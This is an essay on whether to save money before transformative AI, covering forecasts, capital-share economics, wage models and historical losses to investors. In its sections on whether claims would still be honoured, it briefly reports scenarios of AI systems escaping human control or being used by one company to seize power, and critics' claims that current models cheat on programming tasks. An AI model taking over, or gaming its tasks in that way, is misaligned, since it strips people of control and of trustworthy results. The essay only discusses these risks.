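# Saving money before transformative AI in order to spend it afterwards

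## What the question is and how it can be broken down

Saving for a world after transformative AI means putting money aside now, while most people still earn their living by working, to spend once AI can do most of that work. Some savers want the money to live on when they can no longer earn wages. Others want to influence what happens to society or to AI itself. Many people who share their expectations about the technology think this is a poor plan, because the money may be lost in the upheaval, be unnecessary in a very rich world, or count for little compared with what everyone else has saved. Most of the recent debate concerns large donors, who can change whole fields with a grant. An individual with a pension and a brokerage account faces the same uncertainties but has far fewer options.

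Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The kind that matters most to savers is AI that can do most paid human work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. AGI might not be transformative if it is too expensive. For example, most lawyers would keep their jobs if an AI with the same abilities cost ten times as much to hire. The transition is the period from the first large-scale replacement of workers until that replacement is nearly complete. It could be short if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the better systems that result speed it up further.

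Economists call human mental and physical effort labour. Capital is the other productive assets, such as factories, data centres and software, together with financial claims on them, such as shares in a chip maker. A banknote in a drawer is money but not capital, because it produces and earns nothing. National income goes partly to workers and partly to owners of capital, and the owners' part is called the capital share. If a data centre running software can do the work of an office full of employees, the income that went to the employees can go to whoever owns the data centre. A person who owns nothing would then depend on what a government or a benefactor chooses to provide.

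### Two reasons to save

Personal spending goes on the saver's own life, security and family. Influence spending is meant to change how society, AI or the long-run future turns out, for instance by funding research, a campaign or a charity. People who argue about saving often switch between the two, which causes much confusion because an argument against saving for one purpose often doesn't apply to the other.

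Take the argument from abundance. If AI makes food, housing and medicine so cheap that a small sum buys all a person wants, then an extra dollar adds almost nothing to that person's life; in economists' language, its marginal utility is close to zero. That is a serious objection to saving for personal spending. It hardly touches someone who wants to end a disease or protect wild animals, because such a person can keep finding uses for money long after the fridge is full. Competition works the other way round. A donor who hopes to sway a political fight has to worry about how much the other side has saved, whereas a retired couple can eat well however rich their neighbours become. (Some personal wants do behave like contests. There is only so much beachfront, and rich neighbours bid for it.)

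The two savers also give up different things. The personal saver gives up a better flat or a holiday this year. The influence saver may give up the chance to donate to people trying to steer AI before it becomes transformative, and that chance may not come back. Only a few objections apply equally strongly to both savers, and the main one is that nobody will honour the savings.

### How the dispute arose

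In December 2024 the essayist L Rudolf L wrote that he had heard many people say "money won't matter post-AGI", and that this was almost certainly wrong. He argued that money would buy AI labour, making it easier than ever to turn money into results, while people without money would lose the leverage their work now gives them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied that people like him had used the phrase to mean that saving money to spend after AGI is a bad strategy, and had never meant that money would disappear. He argued that the economy might become a command economy with little use for money. Even if money survived, people's wealth before AGI might have little bearing on their wealth afterwards, because humans could lose control of the AI systems, the people in control could redistribute wealth or give it to their favourites, or a war could kill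 the saver. Savings that survived would also do less for their owner, since personal wants would be cheap to satisfy and, in his view, influence is easier to buy now.

L Rudolf L agreed that much of this was possible, but wrote that he was not really interested in whether anyone should save and that opening with the phrase had been "probably a confusing and misleading move". Kokotajlo replied that they had been talking past each other. About a year later, L Rudolf L noted that readers had mostly discussed personal saving and inequality, although he had written the essay about power, human ambition and the danger of a society that stops changing.

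The essay that set off the argument about saving contains very little argument for saving. It grants only in passing that personal finance over the next two to ten years matters more than usual. "Money will be powerful after AGI" sounds similar to "save now", but it only describes what a dollar will do once somebody has it. The case for saving now also depends on whether the saver will still have the dollar, what return it will have earned, and what it could have done in the meantime.

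### A rule for the decision

Kokotajlo's reasons concern different quantities, and giving each quantity a letter keeps them apart. Start with a dollar that the saver could spend today on its best available use, and set the benefit of that spending at 1. Saving the dollar is better if

q·E[h·R·m] + (1 − q)·R0·m0 > 1

where

- q is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the saver's horizon, that is, before the saver would want to spend the money;
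- h is the fraction of the saver's claim that governments, companies and whoever else holds power still honour afterwards;
- R is growth after inflation, as a multiple, so that R = 3 means one dollar has become three;
- m is the value of a dollar then, relative to a dollar spent today;
- R0 and m0 are the same growth and relative value if transformative AI does not arrive.

E stands for expected value, which is the average over all the ways the transition might go, each weighted by its probability. A saved dollar grows to R dollars, the saver keeps a fraction h of them, and each dollar kept does m times as much good as a dollar today. The term multiplied by q covers the futures with transformative AI, and the rest covers the futures without it.

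The personal saver and the influence saver use the same formula with different values of m, because they want different things from a dollar both now and later. If the saver is dead, the personal m is zero, though an heir or a foundation might still spend the money on a cause. A generous public income for everyone lowers m by making the saver's own money less necessary. It does not belong in h, because people who saved nothing also receive it, so it is not part of the return on saving.

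Estimating h, R and m separately and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong answer, because the three are correlated. The explosive growth that would make R enormous would also make most goods cheap, which would lower m for personal spending. It might also cause enough political turmoil to lower h. Two invented scenarios, equally likely if transformative AI arrives, show the size of the error for a personal saver.

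| | h | R | m | h·R·m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and turbulent | 0.2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Slow and orderly | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 51 | 0.405 | 0.9 |

The correct expected value is 0.9, the average of the last column. Multiplying the averages of the other three columns gives 12.4, nearly fourteen times too much, because it combines the hundredfold growth of one world with the secure property and useful dollars of the other. No saver will live in both. Suppose that transformative AI has an even chance of arriving and that saving just breaks even without it (R0 = 2, m0 = 0.5). The correct total is then 0.95, so the saver should spend the dollar. The faulty method gives 6.7, which would imply that the same person should cut spending to the bare minimum in order to save. If property were safest in exactly the worlds where investments grew most, multiplying averages would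 instead make saving look worse than it is.

Changing only m in the fast world, from 0.01 to 0.1, doubles the expected value to 1.8 and raises the total to 1.4, which makes saving the better choice. The higher m might apply to someone who wants to fund a cause and has more uses for money than a consumer has.

### How likely, and how soon

Forecasts of arrival, which supply q, differ by decades. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for the first general AI system was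 September 2032 in mid-March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Experts surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 AI researchers in a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

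Some of this spread comes from differences in definition. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would become automatable, the date moved from 2042 to 2098, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Metaculus's definition includes robotics but not long projects, so 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could meet it and still fail at most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel a question closer to what a saver needs to know, and experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

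The near dates also change a lot. Eli Lifland's median for AGI went from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later, and its biggest cause was a report by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, so outsiders cannot check it.

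There is evidence for moving the estimates in either direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. This supports making the Forecasting Research Institute's dates somewhat earlier, but people who forecast 18 months of progress well may not be as good at predicting when AGI will arrive. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He also warns that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or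 if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

For someone who already saves the right amount for an ordinary future, q does not affect whether to save more. In that future, they would gain nothing by saving a dollar more or less, so R0·m0 equals 1. The rule then implies that saving more is right if E[h·R·m] is above 1 and wrong if it is below, and q affects only the size of the gain or loss.

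The answer is different for someone who has saved too little. Suppose an extra dollar of ordinary retirement saving is worth 1.5 dollars spent today to a thirty-year-old. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts imply, very roughly, a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, about when she might retire. If she thinks money will be worthless to her after transformative AI, the value of saving the dollar is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and she should spend it. If she thinks E[h·R·m] is 0.9, as in the table, the value is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.14, and she should save it, even though saving a dollar only for use after transformative AI would not be worthwhile.

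## Why money may buy more once AI replaces labour

L Rudolf L's argument starts from the claim that rich people can now buy machines and buildings without much trouble, but find it surprisingly hard to buy excellent work. For example, Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he started Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX existed. By 2024 the two companies employed similar numbers of people, yet SpaceX was far ahead. A century earlier, Samuel Langley had generous funding for his flying machine and lost to the Wright brothers, who had a bicycle shop. One reader objected that SpaceX was never short of money, because it had investors, development contracts and its own income. The example therefore doesn't show a poor firm beating a rich one, but Blue Origin still fell behind despite having plenty of money.

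Talent is hard to buy partly because it is scarce and hard to recognise. A buyer who knows no chemistry can't tell a great chemist from a good one, and hiring by credentials shrinks the pool further. The best people also often care more about the work than the pay, so a mathematician who loves elegant proofs will probably not spend her career checking somebody else's code.

AI workers would remove most of these obstacles, because software can be copied and does whatever its owner pays for. Once one buyer discovers that an AI system is excellent at chemistry, anyone who can afford the computer time can run a thousand copies of it. Competition between the copies drives down the price of their work. An investor who now has to find a gifted founder could instead pay for hundreds of start-ups run by AI and see which ones succeed.

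L Rudolf L also argues that people without money would have less bargaining power if machines did the work. Their work is the main thing they can bargain with now. Employers pay for it, strikes hurt because it stops, and governments have reason to educate people whose work makes the country rich. Talented people would also lose their way of overtaking the rich, who could rent AI that is more capable. L Rudolf L concludes that whoever owns significant capital at that point has a permanent advantage.

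Cheap expertise makes everybody's money go further, so a small saver may gain a great deal from it without catching up with the rich. Another reader pointed out that one person with a good AI system could match the output of a large legal team, so a rich opponent could no longer win by overwhelming that person with paperwork. L Rudolf L agreed that this was a big positive effect.

### When capital takes a larger share

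Whether owners of capital as a group get a larger part of national income depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists often describe this with a production function in which one number, the elasticity of substitution σ, captures the ease of replacement:

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. When competition pays each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, the formula gives

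capital income / labour income = (a/(1 − a))·(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Accumulating capital reduces capital's share of income if σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and raises it if σ is above 1, where the exponent is positive. Suppose a is one third, the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, and the capital stock then grows tenfold.

| | Before | Afterwards, σ = 0.5 | Afterwards, σ = 2 |
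|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.43 | 2.96 |
| Capital share | 33% | 5% | 61% |
| Total wages | 0.67 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Total capital income | 0.33 | 0.07 | 1.81 |
| Income per unit of capital | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With σ = 0.5, the extra machines add little without more workers, so machine owners earn less in total than they did with a tenth of the machines. With σ = 2, the machines remain useful without many more workers, and most of the new income goes to machine owners. Wages and output rise in both cases, so a falling labour share need not make workers poorer.

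### What happens to wages on the way

The elasticity σ need not rise for workers to lose their scarcity. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get the same result by letting machines take over more and more tasks. They divide all work into small tasks that depend on one another, so σ between tasks stays below 1. People can do every task. Machines can do only a fraction Φ of them, but they do those as well as people do, unit for unit. Each task open to machines then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining human task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. As long as capital is the more plentiful of the two, labour is the bottleneck and earns more per unit than capital does. This stops when

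Φ = K/(K + L)

Beyond that point, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them have to do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour and tasks depend heavily on each other (σ = 0.2). By their formulas, when machines can do 80% of tasks, workers get about 91% of all income and earn more than six times their wage before any automation. At 91% of tasks, workers get 9% of income and their wage is back to its original level. Almost all of the fall happens after machines can do 83% of tasks. A worker who stopped saving because her pay was rising would have very little time to start again before it fell.

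Over time, wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with capital growth, because more capital makes the remaining human work scarcer again. Korinek and Suh model machines taking over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. Under their illustrative assumptions, which let capital grow by 18% a year in the long run, wages keep pace with the economy if that percentage is below 9. Between 9 and 18, wages still grow, but more slowly than the economy. Above 18, they collapse to what a unit of capital earns. If human work has a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this case with full automation after 20 years and after five. In the five-year version, wages collapse after about three years.

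A collapse in wages might not last. In another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of very hard ones, and wages start to recover around the ninth year, once enough new capital has accumulated. If AI also automates research, productivity can rise so fast that wages grow explosively even as labour's share of income shrinks. Korinek and Suh assume the distribution of task difficulty rather than measure it, so their simulations show what each future would require but not which one a saver should expect.

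### An economy that belongs to its savers

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Historically, capital and labour seem to have been complements (σ below 1), so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and other people's wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed roughly between 20% and 40%, although it recently reached 44% in one measure of American business. The essay also cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

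Full automation would stop that correction from working. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world in which capital is abundant and every good or service has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a close substitute. Nearly all income would then go to owners of capital, making income about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient for ownership of company shares above 0.9.

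From there the gap would widen through compounding, unless governments taxed capital heavily. If two heirs with equal fortunes earn 20% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a quarter of the income, the first will be more than eight times as rich after fifty years, with no wage growth to narrow the gap. The very rich may also get better returns, because some of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

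Trammell and Patel expect wealth to end up with people who start out richest, save most, and find ways to stop themselves and their heirs from spending it. These people would also invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which sets how much to risk in order to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Investors who follow it take substantial risks but never bet everything on something that might fail completely. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who isn't already among the richest to start accumulating early and take unusual risks, but they warn that this person will probably go bust.

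They give that advice to people who care about their share of total wealth. Someone who wants a comfortable life and doesn't mind if others own galaxies has no reason to run a large risk of ending up with nothing.

### Whatever stays scarce

The main economic objection to all this is that automation makes some things plentiful, and income then moves to whatever is still scarce, which may include human company. In June 2026, on Patel's podcast, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, suggested that people will keep paying for work they value partly because a human does it. A doctor might leave the paperwork and most of the medicine to AI but still deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. Imas described an experiment in which people offered real money for art prints. When only one copy existed, they offered much more for a print by a person than for one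 by AI. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print and the same for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The experiment is fairly weak evidence for predictions about a whole economy, and Imas says economists lack data on what people would pay to keep humans in other jobs.

In the same conversation, Trammell accepted that fully automating everything else could raise or lower the capital share. Machines could produce almost unlimited quantities of goods, but if the value of those goods fell faster than their quantity rose, people would spend most of their money on each other's services. Something similar has happened with computing. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cited. That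 may have changed lately, as Patel noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than three years ago.

Trammell would still bet on capital, because machines also produce new kinds of goods. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who knows that automation is coming and reasons that people will soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found a huge range of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. The example is a good reason not to assume that today's list of goods is complete. But it doesn't show how strongly people will want human company when everything else is cheap, which Trammell says could go either way.

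This means a saver's return, the R in the rule for saving, depends on what she plans to buy. Trammell gave the example of one robot that can turn into a hundred in a year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. A saver who wants robots would then earn nearly 10,000%, but one who wants to see the ballet may earn nothing.

Land, minerals and energy are the other bottlenecks. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input that receives 10% of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years, even if some tasks always remain for people. The return on new machines also falls until building more is no longer profitable, so growth stalls. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources receive only about 5% of world income and that this share shows few signs of rising. They think the share would approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually filled the world, but perhaps not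 for a long time. Rules can also create scarcity. If a government stopped issuing permits for power stations, existing holders could charge a great deal for theirs. Imas expects licensing to keep some lawyers employed whatever AI can do, while Trammell thinks such barriers are temporary.

One critic of L Rudolf L expected future inequality to depend on who controls bottlenecks like these, and named chip factories, electricity and rare-earth minerals. L Rudolf L answered that chip factories and power stations are capital. The critic replied that "capital" is too broad a term to be useful, because it also covers ice-cream trucks, and owning one matters far less than owning a rare-earth refinery. L Rudolf L's answer is a fair defence of his claim about owners as a class, but it doesn't show that people who own less important capital, such as the truck, will do well.

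### Newcomers and fallen elites

Another critic of L Rudolf L doubted that money would matter so much, because rich companies often lose today. His example was Google, which invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google had its own chips and data centres and enormous amounts of cash, but in his view it was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2024. Others replied that Google was close behind and that OpenAI, worth about $150 billion and backed by Microsoft, was not poor.

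L Rudolf L himself replied that big companies lose to newcomers for reasons AI would remove. They struggle to pick and promote the right people, and their size makes them slow. If software engineering cost almost nothing, Google could watch for any start-up that began earning money, copy its product at once and offer the copy to its existing customers. He conceded that Google might be too bureaucratic to do this, but he expected some other company to. The reply is plausible for software, but less so where a newcomer wins by seeing what customers want before anyone else does, unless AI is also better at that.

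A similar objection comes from history. The positions of Roman emperors, medieval lords and late nineteenth-century industrialists all looked permanent, but technological change helped to undo them. Trammell and Patel would answer that great fortunes broke up mostly because heirs wasted them or foundations spent them, and because new industries needed new entrepreneurs, who got rich themselves. Machines that do the work of entrepreneurs would already have owners, so new industries would no longer have to make new people rich.

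But old fortunes also shrank because their owners held the wrong assets. Patel observed that a very small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value today, and that before index funds existed a family could hardly have invested in everything. A commenter on Trammell's essay argued that a rapid transition creates new forms of capital that nobody can include in an index in advance, and that AI systems will understand them better than human investors do, so humans as a whole might end up owning almost nothing. Trammell is less worried, because private firms still make up well under 20% of the value of sizeable American companies and the leading AI companies will probably sell shares to the public before long. To stay ahead, today's owners still have to keep moving their money into the right assets, which is harder than being rich when the transition starts.

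### Why a particular saver might not gain

A rise in capital's share of income can leave an individual owner worse off. In the table above, with σ = 2, capital's share rises from 33% to 61%, but someone who owns one unit of capital throughout sees their income from it fall from 0.33 to 0.18, because total capital income, though larger, is spread over ten times as much capital. Automation, by contrast, raises the return on any given stock of capital in Korinek and Suh's model until labour stops being scarce. The building boom that follows can then bring the return back down. They expect AI computing power in particular to follow this pattern, with very high returns while it is scarce and ordinary returns once companies have built enough.

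The owners of a valuable technology may not get most of its benefits. Imas compared electricity, which mostly benefited the people and businesses that used it, with social media, whose profits went to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, a saver with shares across the whole economy will do well, but one who bet everything on an AI company may not. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy. It doesn't produce chips or robots, the building wears out, and much of a city home's value comes from being near people and jobs.

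If capital becomes productive enough to automate most work, Trammell expects either very high interest rates or rapidly falling prices for machine-made goods. Either way, a little saving would buy a lot of consumption a year later. Someone with modest savings in the right assets could then end up far better off, even if they fell further behind the rich.

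## Whether savings would still be honoured afterwards

High returns only help savers who can still collect them. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits and usually to a vote. A bond is a promise by a company or government to repay a loan with interest. A bank balance is money the bank owes its customer, and governments usually guarantee it up to a limit. All three are recorded claims that have value because courts and police enforce them. In the rule for saving, h is the fraction of these claims still honoured after the transition.

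### How a claim could fail

If humans lost control of AI systems far more capable than they are, shares, bonds and bank balances would probably all fail together, because property has always depended on force, whether the owner's or a government's. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they had the stronger army. Shares in the company that built the AI would be no safer than a banknote if the company's board couldn't control the system. Several AI systems might agree to respect each other's property to avoid the losses from fighting, but they would have no obvious reason to include humans.

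A war would affect shares, bonds and bank balances differently. Shares lose value if bombs destroy the company's data centres, and their owner may be unable to sell if the stock exchange has closed. A government that prints money to pay for the war reduces what bonds and bank balances can buy. An enemy government may also seize whatever foreigners own in its territory. Kokotajlo's example of such a war is a final struggle over AGI between the United States and China.

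In a command economy, a central authority decides what to produce and who gets it. Shares would pay nothing if companies no longer made profits for their owners. The government could cancel its bonds, or repay them in money that buys only what the planners put on sale. Money in the bank would be limited in the same way. A country could end up with a command economy even if nobody in power objected to private wealth. One of L Rudolf L's readers suggested that governments might take over much of the economy to stop increasingly dangerous technology from doing irreversible harm.

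Heavy taxation is more familiar. A government can tax dividends, shares or bank deposits, and it can let inflation reduce the value of its bonds. Savers keep their claims, but the claims are worth less, so h might be 0.6 rather than zero. AI systems could also redistribute wealth, if their makers gave them that aim. A system that cared about everybody would have little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was switched on.

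Redistribution could also favour a small group. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the leaders of the winning AI project decide who prospers, using AI servants that talk to everyone and report on them. A saver's shares, bonds and bank balance might all remain legally valid in that world, but they would matter less than being on good terms with the leaders.

The slowest way to deprive savers of their wealth does not require seizing it. A company's main owners can sell it cheaply to another firm they own, or pay themselves large salaries instead of paying dividends to all shareholders. They can also issue themselves new shares at a low price, which dilutes everyone else's. Laws protect small shareholders from much of this, but a company with very capable AI may find gaps in the law faster than regulators can close them. Bondholders could face the same problem if a borrower offered to replace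 their bonds with new ones on terms too complicated to assess. For bank deposits, fraud is the more likely danger. A hacked phone could show its owner a false balance, invented news to explain it and a fake helpline to confirm it.

Good AI advice would help small savers defend themselves against tricks like these, but not against a government that stopped enforcing their claims.

### Why claims might survive

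L Rudolf L expects money to last because even a very rich world has limited resources and needs some way to allocate them. Prices do this well when many people or AI systems trade. They would become unnecessary if one superintelligent system (an AI far more capable than any human) planned everything, but he thinks that outcome is far from certain. One critic replied that the first superintelligence would take control before a second could appear. Another reader thought several might arise at around the same time. Trade between AI systems would keep prices in use, but humans might still have nothing to spend.

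The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the forecast AI 2027, defends the possibility of a more gradual transition. AI companies publish specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. Alexander expects future versions to keep telling models to serve users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. If the models comply, today's economy could turn into the next one without anyone resetting who owns what. The people running AI companies and governments are mostly rich, so they have good reasons to preserve existing ownership. A revolution would be as hard to organise as usual, and there would be little time for one.

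Small savers benefit from this self-interest as long as the law that protects a billionaire's shares also protects theirs. L Rudolf L adds that humans' main advantage over AI systems is that humans already own most things. He thinks that if property rights collapsed, people's chances of surviving would be poor too. Savers may therefore be less likely to end up alive and well but with nothing than the list of dangers suggests, although this could happen in a command economy.

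Alexander's critics doubt that the models would follow their specifications. Current models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, and the specifications are written for chatbots, so training on them may not control a system that could seize power. Alexander agrees that today's models are not fully aligned and says only that this kind of alignment might succeed.

The critics also worry about the people in charge of AI companies. Alexander thinks a chief executive would struggle to take over secretly, because he would need help from staff who could resign or alert the government. But a whole company might use its AI against everyone else, which would require less secrecy within the company. The insiders would then have no strong reason to share the proceeds with outside shareholders. One participant in the debate thought a board might divide control of a superintelligence according to shareholdings,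 but put the chance of this at only about 1–2%. He also thought that in more than 90% of futures with superintelligence, the AI would not care about property rights.

Those numbers are guesses about AI that could take over the world. AI that can do most office work is a much smaller threat to courts and share registers. A person who needs her savings to cover the first five years after losing her job can therefore give h a fairly high value. Someone who hopes to influence society a century later needs their savings to still be honoured after every later increase in what AI can do.

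### What past disasters did to savings

In *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that over thousands of years, only violent events have substantially reduced economic inequality. He names mass-mobilisation wars, revolutions, state collapses and plagues, all of which destroyed the fortunes of the rich. In Stanford News' *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, he says that the Second World War "uniformly hugely reduced inequality". Inequality has tended to rise in stable times, which is fairly encouraging for owners if the transition is peaceful.

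Stock-market records give a better idea of how large the losses could be. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, collected about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, revolution, hyperinflation and closed exchanges. They used these to simulate 30-year investments. An investor in one country's shares had a 12.1% chance of losing money after inflation. In the worst 1% of cases, a dollar shrank to 14 cents or less. Using American data alone, they would have estimated the chance of a loss at 1.2%.

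*The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021) compared four investments over a 30-year horizon, using data from 38 countries. Bills, which are short-term loans to a government, are the closest of the four to a bank deposit.

| | Average value of $1 after 30 years, after inflation | Chance of a loss | Chance of a loss when domestic shares also lose |
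|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic shares | $7.45 | 12.6% | – |
| Foreign shares | $7.83 | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| Government bonds | $2.34 | 26.8% | 61.0% |
| Government bills | $1.32 | 36.9% | 60.4% |

The apparently safe investments lost value most often, because inflation reduced what their fixed payments could buy. They were also likely to fail in the same periods as domestic shares, so holding both shares and bonds from one country gave less protection than it seemed. Foreign shares did much better.

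These figures don't measure expropriation directly. Japanese shares, for example, lost 21% after inflation in the 30 years from the end of 1989, although nobody confiscated them. A saver who estimates R from such data has already counted many wars and revolutions, so deducting for them through h as well would count them twice.

Complete losses have happened too. Investment Officer, a financial news site, lists the Russian stock market in 1917 and 2022, the Chinese market in 1949, and German bonds in the hyperinflation of 1922–23. Russia's market was just behind Germany's in size in 1900, according to MoneyWeek's *Why optimistic investors will triumph over doom and gloom*. The St Petersburg exchange closed in August 1914, reopened briefly in 1917 and then stayed shut for 75 years, according to Investment Office, an investment website. In 2022, sanctions and Russian restrictions cut off foreign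 shareholders while the companies kept operating, so a share's value depended on its owner's nationality.

Somebody who had invested across the world would have lost much less. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarises an attempt by the economists William Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion to include markets that had disappeared in estimates of global returns. An index of the surviving markets returned 5.35% a year between 1921 and 1995. The return fell to 4.74% when they added the failed markets and assumed that each had lost half its value, which leaves the investor with about a third less money after 75 years. Losses in Russia and China were larger than the assumed half, but the world investor still came out far ahead.

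*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) found that American share prices rose by 4.3% a year, after inflation, from 1921 to 1996. The median for other countries was 0.8%. American savers who judge the safety of shares by their own country's past are therefore relying on the luckiest case.

A saver can't count on selling before a market closes. Markets that closed for good had fallen by 27% in the year before, compared with 16% for those that later recovered, so a sharp fall didn't reliably show whether a closure would be permanent. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, found that an index of geopolitical threats did not predict world share returns a month or a year ahead. They also found that shares and bonds had each lost more than 70% after inflation several times, while a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds had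 never lost more than half.

Governments that stop paying their debts usually pay something in the end. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) examined 327 restructurings of government debt to foreign private lenders since 1815. Lenders' losses ranged from nothing to everything and averaged about 45%. *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2019) found that complete repudiation was rare, and that high interest payments had more than compensated investors for the risk. But *Sovereign Haircuts* also found that the worst losses often accompanied political disasters. A bad transition to transformative AI might well be such a disaster.

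### How far the past is a guide

Nothing in these records resembles humans losing control to AI. They are more relevant to war, revolution and taxation, although AI could change how those work too. Mass warfare reduced inequality partly because governments needed millions of soldiers and workers and taxed the rich to pay for the war. Plagues reduced it partly because workers became scarce, which raised their wages. Neither effect would be strong in an economy where machines did the fighting and the work, but revolution and state collapse could still ruin owners.

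Governments that default have also had a reason to settle with lenders, since they might want to borrow again. A government that received most of its income from a few AI companies might not care whether ordinary savers trusted it. It would have less reason to maintain good courts for small businesses if it no longer depended on their taxes. On the other hand, governments have often seized or inflated away savings because they were desperate for money. A government with a rapidly growing economy could afford to leave savers alone.

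Diversification is the most doubtful part of the comparison. Foreign shares protected investors from a revolution in Russia because the New York market stayed open. If one company or country gained control of the most powerful AI, there might be nowhere else to invest. A smaller disaster can also close many markets at once, as the outbreak of war did in 1914. Taylor (2014) notes in *August 1914* that stock markets returned to their prewar level of international integration only after the fall of Communism.

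The historical risks alone would not usually decide whether to save. Suppose a saved dollar would be worth 1.3 times as much as a dollar spent today if it were fully honoured. Saving is then worthwhile if h averages more than about 0.77. Taking off a tenth for ordinary political disasters leaves a value of 1.17, so saving is still worthwhile. The dangers specific to AI would have to remove roughly another 15% to change the answer. Someone who thinks a takeover is quite likely will easily expect a loss that large, but someone who expects a gradual transition may not.

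### What redistribution would do to a private nest egg

If governments share out the gains from AI, how they do it matters to people who already have savings. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control ordinary people would have over the capital that supports them. It doesn't cover how governments would raise the money, so the last column of the table below is an inference.

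| Proposal | What people would get | What it could mean for private savings |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts that wealthy owners expect of each other | Spares them, but savers may still need them |
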